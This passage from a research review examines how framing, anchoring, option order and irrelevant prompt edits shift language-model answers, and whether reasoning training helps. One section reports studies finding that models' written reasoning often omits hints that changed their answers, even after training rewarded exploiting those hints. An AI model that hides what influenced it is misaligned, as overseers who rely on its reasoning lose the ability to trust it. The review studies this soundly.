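Zhang and colleagues' most effective remedy was to restate the probabilities in one standard form. Whether the user mentions a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the model receives the same sentence, which gives both figures. In a test of three models on 32 scenarios, this reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%.

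This is weaker evidence about the models than it sounds, because the two prompts are identical once both contain the same sentence about probabilities. The remaining 6.7% is just variation between runs, close to the 7.1% mentioned earlier for repeated runs of the same wording. The remedy is useful if software can reliably find and restate the probabilities in a real conversation. An alternative was to leave the probabilities as they were and tell the model to work out both figures and ignore the positive or negative phrasing. This tests the model's own ability to disregard the frame, and it reduced the rate only to 22.8%.

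Zhang and colleagues point out that consistent advice isn't necessarily good. Their standard sentence puts the chance of success first, and a version that began with the chance of failure might lead to equally consistent but more cautious recommendations.

### Questions with a correct answer

These gambles and dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so a changed choice shows that a model is inconsistent but not which choice is wrong. In *Framing QA*, published in September 2026, Kim, Bean and colleagues introduced a benchmark of questions with answers chosen by experts in law, medicine and finance, plus a set of instructions for simulated robots. They tested nine open models on the text questions, all answering directly.

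In one legal example, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed and asks whom to file the claim against. The correct category is "courts", and one of the wrong ones is "consumer". With neutral wording, the nine models answered between 55% and 62% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 90% when the prompt favoured the correct answer, and was between 48% and 62% when the prompt favoured a wrong one. Seven models did worse with prompts that favoured a wrong answer than with neutral ones, and the other two did slightly better.

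Naming a wrong answer in the question was more harmful than adding a misleading premise. A named answer may also be a real hint, since a lawyer who asks whether a case is a consumer matter probably has some reason to think it is. In that respect, these results resemble anchoring more than they resemble the disease problem.

Kim and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. On yes-or-no questions, no model met this standard for any case. But each case had more than 54 yes-or-no versions, and a model with 95% accuracy and independent errors would answer 54 in a row correctly only about 6% of the time. Average accuracy on these questions was also only 52% to 61%, compared with about 50% for always answering "yes".

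Some of the questions are also ambiguous. When a case does belong in the courts category, the correct answer to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is "no". Someone who replied "yes", meaning "yes, it is a courts question", would be marked wrong despite understanding the case. The multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, and on those the models answered every version correctly in 1.4% to 35.2% of cases.

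Shafiei and colleagues tested whether comparative words affect simple arithmetic, where the right answer is clear-cut. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drafted pairs of word problems, and the researchers filtered and checked them, keeping 300. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with 14 prompts for each pair. Without a comparative word as a cue, the models tended to answer "more" when they were wrong. Adding the word "equal" could make a model answer "equal" in up to 94% of the cases where that was wrong, a mistake the models rarely made without the cue.

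Most of these error rates fell below 30% when the models wrote out their working freely. Requiring the working and the answer in a fixed data format helped less. Some of the remaining errors weren't arithmetic errors. A model might correctly work out that Person B spent more, but then write that Person A spent less, repeating the word "less" from the prompt. The test would count the answer "less" as wrong.

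Comparative words didn't always pull answers toward themselves. When a remark at the end of the prompt suggested that Person A often spends less, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" in 58% of the cases where it could make that mistake, compared with 46% with no remark and 25% after a remark that Person A often spends more. The task was to compare Person B with Person A, so a remark that A often spends less hints that B spends more. Sonnet seems to have followed the meaning of the irrelevant remark instead of repeating its words. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that assumptions about demographic groups could explain this pattern, but it also appeared in prompts that didn't mention any group.

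## What training and longer reasoning change

Reasoning models might be able to correct a first impression by thinking it over, as people sometimes can. Earlier results are mixed. Writing out their reasoning made models less likely to repeat misleading comparative words in Shafiei and colleagues' arithmetic problems, but it hardly reduced the damage from word-level edits in Brittlebench. Two studies from 2026 compared reasoning and conversational models directly and seem to reach opposite conclusions.

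### Choices between gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge and colleagues offered the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people, using only three basic pairs. The table adds each option's expected value (the payoff multiplied by its probability).

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
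| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Ge and colleagues presented each pair of options once with money to win and once with money to lose. They also swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical explanation. Every model answered each version ten times.

One study compared the answers of models and people with those of a hypothetical agent who always picks the option with the higher expected value. The commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent. The conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed below 0.5, and people were at 0.14. But the conversational models weren't very human-like either, since no commercial model had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices.

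To measure the effect of order, let *p* be the share of runs in which a model chooses a particular option. Then

order consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(listed first) − *p*(listed second)|

A model that takes the sure 3,500 in 90% of runs when it comes first and 40% when it comes second scores 0.5 on that pair, the difference between the two rates. Reasoning models were almost perfectly consistent across the two orders, while order strongly influenced the conversational models. The pattern was broadly the same for asking models to explain their choice, which affected the conversational models much more than the reasoning models.

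Someone who decided by tossing a coin would also score 1, because *p* would always be 0.5. Randomness doesn't explain the reasoning models' scores, since they nearly always gave the same answer to the same prompt. But comparing them with people is harder, because the human *p* is an average over 360 individuals. Their disagreement with one another keeps *p* closer to 0.5 and makes large gaps less likely.

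Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models were more sensitive than people to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. Their measure is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

This test compares winning 3,500 with losing 3,500, which are different outcomes, whereas both wordings of the disease problem describe the same outcomes. The formula gives a better score when preferences reverse between the gain and the loss. Suppose someone takes the sure gain of 3,500 and also accepts the sure loss of 3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing 5,000. If *p* is the share of sure choices, it is 1 both times, so this consistently cautious person scores 0. Someone who takes the sure gain but gambles to avoid the sure loss scores 1, even though prospect theory was designed to explain that pattern. The people's good score may therefore be poor evidence about whether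 wording affects them, and a conversational model could score badly just by being cautious. The results for order are better evidence that reasoning models ignore irrelevant features.

### Training in mathematics

Ge and colleagues compared the conversational and reasoning versions of three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Olmo 3. In each pair, the version trained in mathematical reasoning was much closer to the expected-value agent, so they conclude that this training is a key difference between the two types of model. This may be because a model that multiplies 5,000 by 0.8 and compares the result with 3,500 gets the same answer whichever option comes first.

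A reasoning version differs from its conversational counterpart in both its training and how much it writes before answering. Olmo 3 suggests that the training alone may not be enough to change a model's behavior. Its developers made the 7-billion-parameter conversational version by further training an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, but it still behaved like the other conversational models. Either the further training undid the effect of the reasoning training, or reasoning training mainly helps a model that writes its reasoning out.

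Asking conversational models to explain their choices doesn't have the same effect. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most of them closer to the expected-value agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The prompts asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so the models may often have named their choice before the explanation could influence it.

Having a model write out its reasoning before it chooses can also fail to remove an order effect. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters had to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated position bias grew in three of them, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1. In Qwen 3 it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the model favoured the opposite position more strongly than it had favoured the original one. These are all small models, so the results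 may not apply to larger ones.

The reasoning models' advantage on gambles also depended on how Ge and colleagues presented the odds. When they replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the commercial reasoning models behaved moderately less like the expected-value agent, and most of the open ones behaved much less like it. Some change is reasonable, because the two gambles in the first pair are so close that a list of 20 payoffs can easily make the worse one look better.

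### Business decisions

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 short scenarios about management decisions, five for each of six biases. Every scenario had a control version and a treatment version that added something meant to trigger the bias. The models answered by choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options, ten times per version, with several limits on how long they could reason. This took 12,350 calls.

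The score for each scenario is

*s* = *k* × (*μ*ₜ − *μ*c) / (*n* − 1)

Here *μ*ₜ and *μ*c are the average option numbers in the treatment and control versions, and *n* is the number of options. The value of *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model moved in the direction expected of people.

Suppose the control version asks what share of a budget to allocate to a project, with 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the average choice rises from option 5.0 to option 6.6, the score is

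*s* = 1 × (6.6 − 5.0) / 10 = 0.16

which is a shift of 16 percentage points toward the anchor. A fall from 5.0 to 3.4 would give −0.16.

The table gives the average scores across all models and reasoning limits. The *p*-values come from tests on the five scenario averages and are corrected for testing six biases.

| Bias | Typical human tendency | Average score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Moving toward a number mentioned beforehand | +0.163 | .037 |
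| Framing | Choosing differently under gain and loss wording | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | Weighing losses more than equal gains | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence for an existing belief | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment | Persisting with a failing plan after investing in it | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability | Overrating the likelihood of things that come to mind easily | −0.035 | .256 |

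Only anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as it does in humans, and it did so in all seven models. Its standardized effect size, the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was *d* = 1.89. This value is large because the shifts were fairly consistent, even though they averaged only about a sixth of the scale.

The framing effect was reliably in the opposite direction. Scores for loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment were also negative in every model, but each bias was tested on five scenarios, so the choice of scenarios could account for the results. Loss aversion had the largest average score, but its scores also varied the most across scenarios.

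To test whether reasoning helps, Kraishan compared the absolute value of *s* in models with and without reasoning. In all four model families, it was slightly larger for the reasoning model than for the same or a related model without reasoning. The average difference was 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). A substantial benefit from reasoning is therefore unlikely on these scenarios, where the typical absolute value was between 0.24 and 0.30, but the interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes matters worse.

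More reasoning didn't reliably help either, although the models' token use often didn't follow Kraishan's limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens under each limit, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used well over 1,000 at every setting and often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 responded as intended, going from no reasoning to averages of 437, 575 and 620 tokens, but its biases stayed about the same size.

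Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering did slightly better. In Kraishan's test, this reduced anchoring in all five scenarios designed to measure it, but the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .057). Even this small reduction is interesting, because if anchors worked mainly by making their own tokens more likely, we might expect repeating them to strengthen the effect.

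Instructions against bias don't always help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that discouraged a bias with prompts that drew attention to it, using three conversational models. Discouraging a preference for the first option improved the paper's measure of position bias by 40.5 points. For judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, results were 4.4 points worse with the discouraging prompts.

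### Reconciling the two studies

GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 was nearly insensitive to order in the gambles, but on the business scenarios the average size of its bias scores was 0.275, compared with 0.249 for its conversational counterpart.

The difference between the tasks probably matters. A model can evaluate a gamble with stated odds using a calculation that doesn't depend on the order of the options. There is no such formula for how much of a budget a manager should spend, so a model can reason at length and still treat 74% as a sensible starting point. It might even take the number as a hint about what the manager has in mind.

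The scoring may matter as much as the tasks. Kraishan assumes that the control and treatment versions contain the same relevant information, so he counts any systematic shift as a bias. But he points out that someone who maximized expected value would produce the negative scores for loss aversion. If so, the two versions of those scenarios differ in a relevant way, and a model that calculates correctly gets a large bias score. Ge and colleagues would call the same behaviour rational. Loss aversion makes up 44% of the sum of the absolute values of the six averages in the table, so it could hide an improvement elsewhere.

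Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.1 reasoned too briefly, since 117 tokens left little room to revise an answer. Short reasoning can't fully explain the result, because DeepSeek-R1 typically used around 1,600 tokens and did no better than its related model. Kraishan's results don't extend to much longer reasoning.

Both studies also use very few test items. Ge and colleagues tested the difference between the two types of model by resampling answers to the same three pairs of gambles. The difference would probably reappear with these gambles (*p* < .001), but it might not appear with others. Kraishan treated each scenario as one observation, which is stricter but leaves only five observations per bias.

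Studies disagree on the direction of the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand's conversational models gambled more under loss wording, as people do, but in Kraishan's scenarios even the conversational models shifted in the opposite direction from people. When seven models from four families all shift the same way, the cause could be something the models share, the scenarios, or the way the benchmark scores them. A better test would describe identical outcomes in both gain and loss wording, use many new problems, and switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

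### Where the biases come from

Developers first train a model to predict text in a huge collection of documents (pretraining). They then train it on examples of instructions and good answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's ratings of its replies (human feedback). Biases could come from any of these stages.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after the later stages of training. One test covers the certainty effect. People choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and then between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility should choose the same amount both times. Many people switch to the $3,000 when it becomes certain.

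The bias score is the share of answers that choose the target option in the treatment version minus the share that choose it in the control version. If a model chooses a $3,000 option 90% of the time when the money is certain and 70% of the time when it isn't, the score is 0.20. With instruction tuning, the score rose from 0.00 to 0.24 for GPT-3 and from 0.03 to 0.29 for Mistral 7B. A version of GPT-3 that was also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, also grew in most comparisons.

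A low score before tuning doesn't prove that the bias was absent, so the later training may not be its source. In another of the tests, the original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option whatever it was, so it couldn't show a bias that depends on the content of the options. The untuned Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when it was given a few solved examples of the answer format, so the tendency may have come from pretraining but not shown up until the model could follow the task.

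Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and instruction data in a follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. If pretraining caused the biases, they should be similar in models with the same pretraining, and if instruction data caused them, in models with the same instruction data.

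Pretraining affected the models' biases more than instruction data did. Models with different pretraining were on average 12% further apart in their biases than models with the same pretraining, while different instruction data made a difference of only 4%. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained gave the same overall result.

Neither influence divided the models sharply. The silhouette score, another measure of how well groups separate, ranges from −1 to 1. It was 0.10 for grouping by pretraining and 0.03 for grouping by instruction data. Chance also affected the results. When Itzhak and colleagues retrained OLMo on its own instruction data, the average biases correlated at only 0.49 with those of the original tuned model. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" here includes more than the training text. The main experiment adjusted only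 a limited set of added parameters, which may have restricted how much the instruction data could change the models.

More recent evidence suggests that pretraining and later training contribute different kinds of bias. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly or a random number. They then placed the same question in 30 everyday scenarios. Their depth score is

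depth = share of direct answers that match the favourite × share of answers in scenarios that match it

A version of Olmo 3 always named the monarch butterfly when asked directly and named it in 93% of the scenarios, which gives a depth of 0.93. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly but in only 13% of the scenarios, which gives a depth of 0.09. Vo and colleagues call a bias deep if one answer makes up more than 65% of the direct answers and the depth is above 0.40, and shallow if the answer passes 65% but the depth is lower.

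| Stage of Olmo 3 | Questions with deep bias | Questions with shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

So most of the deep biases were present from the start, and the later stages mainly added preferences that depend on the wording. Part of this increase may occur because the model varies its answers less, since a bias counts as shallow only if one answer dominates. Different answers can also be reasonable in different scenarios, since a good number for a raffle ticket need not be a good one for a classroom warm-up. These preferences aren't the same as anchoring or framing, but the pattern fits the experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, in which instruction tuning made visible the tendencies that came from pretraining.

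### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning may not reveal when something irrelevant has influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this on early models by adding cues to the prompt. For example, they rearranged the options in the solved examples so that the correct answer was always (A), or included a suggestion of which answer was right. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the written explanations rarely mentioned them and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

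Later experiments added hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model answers C to the original question but A when the prompt hints that A is correct, the hint probably changed the answer, so researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so longer reasoning is not a sign that the model has acknowledged the hint. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

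*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Low rates are therefore not inevitable in reasoning models. A model's training and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

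These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance. A keyword search found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. A model can also mention a hint without recognizing its influence, for example by quoting the hint, claiming to ignore it and still following it.

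A model may be more likely to mention a hint that conflicts with the rest of its reasoning, because the conflict gives it a problem to discuss. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Many of the influences described earlier would be even harder for a model to acknowledge than a hint. A hint such as "The professor thinks it's A" is a statement that the model can discuss and might reasonably take into account, but a preference for the first option, or a shift caused by a missing colon, need not appear in its reasoning.

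### People also misidentify the causes of their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a close human parallel to position bias. Shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

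Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't observe the causes of their judgments and report a plausible cause instead. In several experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. People can still be right about their reasons. Someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast will usually say so, and an outsider would guess the same.

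People can even defend a choice they didn't make, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes secretly swapped in the other one by sleight of hand. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, sometimes citing features that the face they had actually chosen didn't have.

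A speaker whose explanation leaves out a cause may therefore still be able to respond to reasons. But the comparison is limited because the shoppers explained their choices afterward, so their explanations couldn't have influenced what they chose. A reasoning model writes its reasoning before it answers, so the answer can depend on that reasoning. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. According to Young, when Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, the answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and much less in others.

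## Whether models respond to meaning as well as to surface form

Tests that change only irrelevant features can't show whether a model follows the meaning of a prompt. Experimenters also have to change something that should affect the answer.

### Receptivity and reactivity

Philosophers face a similar problem with people. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are morally responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognize what reasons there are, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. A smoker who knows that smoking is dangerous but lights another cigarette has recognized a reason without acting on it.

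Fischer and Ravizza require more receptivity than reactivity. For receptivity, the reasons that someone recognizes must form an understandable pattern. If an investor would see a 40% chance of success as a reason to refuse the startup, but not a 20% chance, we would doubt that the investor was following the odds without further explanation. For reactivity, the same process need only lead to a different action in one possible situation where there is sufficient reason for that action. People can therefore be responsible for what they do even if they often fail to act on good reasons.

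A language model could fail in either way. It might not register that a fact in the prompt has changed, or it might restate the new fact correctly and still give its old answer. The final answer alone can't tell these failures apart. (Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the person's own and that it respond to some moral reasons, so a model that responded to reasons in a prompt wouldn't thereby be responsible for anything.)

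### A two-sided test

Combining relevant and irrelevant edits gives four possible results:

| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant edit | Follows the reason | Misses the reason |
| Irrelevant edit | Reacts to surface form | Ignores surface form |

Suppose two models each get 100 relevant edits, all of which should change the answer, and 100 irrelevant ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

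| Invented model | Relevant edits: changed / same | Irrelevant edits: changed / same | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks reasons imperfectly | 80 / 20 | 15 / 85 | 65 |
| Reacts to surface form alone | 15 / 85 | 15 / 85 | 0 |

A test with only irrelevant edits would give both models the same score. The relevant edits show that one model usually changes its answer when the reasons change, although it fails to do so for 20 relevant edits and also changes its answer after 15 irrelevant ones.

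The comparison is only fair if both kinds of edit change the text by a similar amount. If the relevant edits rewrote whole sentences while the irrelevant ones removed a comma, the second model might change 40 answers after relevant edits and 15 after irrelevant ones. It would seem to respond to meaning when it was only reacting to bigger edits. Experimenters also need to check that the new answer is correct, since a model could change its answer because an unfamiliar word confused it. A model may also have learned that "not" usually reverses an answer, so experimenters should sometimes add "not" where it doesn't change the correct answer.

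Content and surface form are also hard to separate inside a model. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that edits that changed the meaning affected the later layers more than matched superficial edits did. But rewrites that preserved the meaning also had strong effects, sometimes stronger than those of edits that changed it.

### Early evidence that meaning mattered little

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models need a sensible instruction to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A proper prompt might use the phrase "Are we justified in saying" to introduce the second sentence, while a misleading one might ask whether the text is grammatical. T0++, an early model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% with both. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored 52.7%,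 because all the sentences were grammatical. It still scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

In most of the other experiments, Webson and Pavlick trained models on between 4 and 256 labelled examples. The models learned as fast with irrelevant sentences as with proper instructions. This is less surprising, because the labels reveal the task, and a person who had seen 32 solved examples would also learn to ignore an irrelevant sentence.

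Meaning still had some effect on these models' performance. Only T0++ did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind. The choice of answer words had a larger effect. After 32 examples, a small model's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant this.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether few-shot examples need correct labels. They gave six models, the largest of them GPT-3, 16 examples at a time and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The models seemed to use the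 examples to identify the kind of text and the possible answers, and to choose between those answers using what they had learned in training.

Random labels are a weak test of whether models learn from the examples, though. With two possible labels, about half the random ones are correct, so someone who already knew what a positive review looks like would probably assume the labeller had been careless. Reversing every label is a better test because it gives the model a consistent pattern to follow.

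### Reversed labels and identical labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a test in which the labels on the examples in the prompt were reversed. Answers were still scored against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%. The accuracy of one large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where perfect reversal would have given 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing. PaLM, a family of Google models, reached 31%, but versions trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow reversed ones.

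It isn't obvious what a model should do here, because the ordinary meaning of "positive" and the pattern in the examples support different answers. But the large drop shows that the pairing of texts and labels can matter a great deal, which one might doubt from Min and colleagues' results alone.

Later results are mixed. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested could learn reversed labels from examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels on about 52% of film reviews, roughly chance level. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also found that models did badly when they could learn only from examples in the prompt, and much better after fine-tuning.

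Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label result and then gave every example in the prompt the same label. The six models tested had up to 8 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models classified at most 12% of dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight.

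Eight identical labels are some evidence that the answer is always "cat", so this isn't clearly a mistake. Liu therefore tried a mixture of five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "orb". The models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. He concludes that the models retrieve an answer from the list of labels instead of inferring the task. But a person who had seen eight animals called "foo" or "orb" would probably use one of those words too.

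Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers of a small Llama model almost every time, even when the answer in every example was "cat", but the later layers overrode it. This resembles receptivity without reactivity, or recognizing a reason without acting on it. The comparison is loose because a researcher may be able to extract information from a layer even if the model hasn't recognized it as a reason.

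### One-word changes to programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested newer models with both harmless and important edits to 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They edited each description in up to ten steps, by deleting text, swapping an important word (such as "max" for "min"), or replacing an ordinary word with an obscure technical term. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 11,853 answers. Ismailov and Asanova ran the code on the tests for the original problem, so passing after a swap suggests that the model solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

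The paper reports that 85% of answers still passed after 90% of the prompt was deleted, while only 54% changed in response to a swapped word. Both figures are for the three models without extended reasoning, with the original function name left in the prompt. The 90% may be too high. The paper describes each step as deleting 10% of the remaining text, so ten steps would leave about 35% of the prompt (0.9¹⁰) and remove about 65%.

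An answer counted as reacting to a swap if it failed the original tests, but the models also failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. If the usual pass rate was 88%, the swaps lowered it to 46%, a relative drop of about 48% (42 / 88). Failing the original tests also doesn't show that the code solved the new problem. Some swaps may have left the original solution valid, in which case the model was right not to change it.

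Ismailov and Asanova conclude that models often treat important edits as noise, but their results also support a more favourable reading. Deleting most of a description hardly affected the pass rate, while swapping at most ten words roughly halved it. If models reacted only to the amount of changed text, the deletions would have lowered the pass rate more than the swaps.

Memorization could explain many of the missed changes, as well as how a model could pass with so little of the description left. LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may recognize a problem from a few words and reproduce the usual solution. Replacing the function name with the neutral word "solved" reduced the median pass rate from over 85% to 65% after deletions and from 46% to 34% after swaps.

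The function name is also a clue to the task. If the description asks for the smallest profit but the function is still called maxProfit, a programmer might reasonably suspect a typo in the description. Hiding the name removes this conflict but also gives the model less information about the task, so not every additional failure shows closer attention to the swapped word.

A model that reuses a familiar solution has still failed to respond to a relevant change. But it might handle such changes better in unfamiliar problems, so these results may not apply beyond well-known ones. A better experiment would use new problems, with a separate set of tests for each edited version.

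Reasoning didn't make the models more sensitive to these edits. With the function names hidden, the reasoning versions passed the original tests slightly more often than the non-reasoning versions after technical terms were added (by 4.0 points), and swaps produced no clear difference. Their written reasoning often changed considerably while the code still solved the original problem. One problem asked for the number of unbroken runs of "non-space characters" in a text. Ismailov and Asanova changed "characters" to "phonemes" (units of sound) and then "morphemes" (units of meaning), but every model still split the text at the spaces. One reasoning model wrote "characters (morphemes)", so it had apparently noticed the new word but not acted on it. However, "non-space morphemes" makes so little sense that reading it as "characters" may have been the best response.

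### Irrelevant prompts with and without meaning

In a paper published in May 2026, Batorski and colleagues searched for irrelevant instructions that steer models. They had a language model write 24 candidates and used a filter to reject any with words related to the task, such as "calculate" for mathematics. They tested the rest on questions with known answers, kept the best five and had the model write variations on them, for three rounds.

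The largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks with the irrelevant prompts, 68.0% with prompts from an optimizer that was allowed to describe the task, and 60.1% with the best general-purpose instruction. In the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did slightly worse than the best alternative.

The prompts may have worked partly by changing the form of the answer. With one prompt, selected for medical questions, the smallest Qwen model scored 0.1% on school mathematics problems, though it could score over 50% with other prompts. The prompt seems more likely to have produced the wrong kind of reply, such as a letter instead of a number, than to have removed the model's ability to do arithmetic.

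To test whether the prompts' meaning mattered, Batorski and colleagues replaced them with gibberish, keeping only enough English to specify the output format. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on graduate-level science questions with gibberish and 54.4% with readable prompts, so the personas and rituals weren't needed for the improvement. But meaning did affect how often the model chose option A, which it did 99.7% of the time with readable prompts that used themes of coming first and 56.7% of the time with gibberish.

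A model can therefore respond to the meaning of a passage even when that meaning gives no reason for the response. The effect of the passage about being first depended on what its words meant, although the passage gives no reason to think that option A is the correct answer to a science question.

Plain instructions could still have a much larger effect than irrelevant prompts. When told to always give a prime number, Qwen3.5-27B did so 65.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the best irrelevant prompt. For the instruction to give numbers below 10, the rates were 78.0% and 18.3%. The three smaller models showed no such advantage for the prime-number instruction, and two of them gave primes slightly less often with it than with the irrelevant prompt.

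### Beliefs measured with many prompts

All of these experiments measure how a model's individual answers change. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead treat each answer as a noisy measurement of an underlying belief. If a model acts as though it has a belief about a patient's risk of kidney disease, that belief should help predict both whether it will recommend a test and whether it will accept a bet on the diagnosis.

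In one study, nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game about hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision.

Let *z* be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt, Smolin and Wilder assume that

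logit *P*(yes) = *α* + *β* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The values of *α* and *β* belong to the prompt and stay the same for every patient, while *z* belongs to the patient and stays the same for every prompt. They require *β* to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2, a model with a belief of 10% says "yes" 16% of the time, one with a belief of 20% says it half the time, and one with a belief of 30% says it 75% of the time. The decision threshold is therefore 20%.

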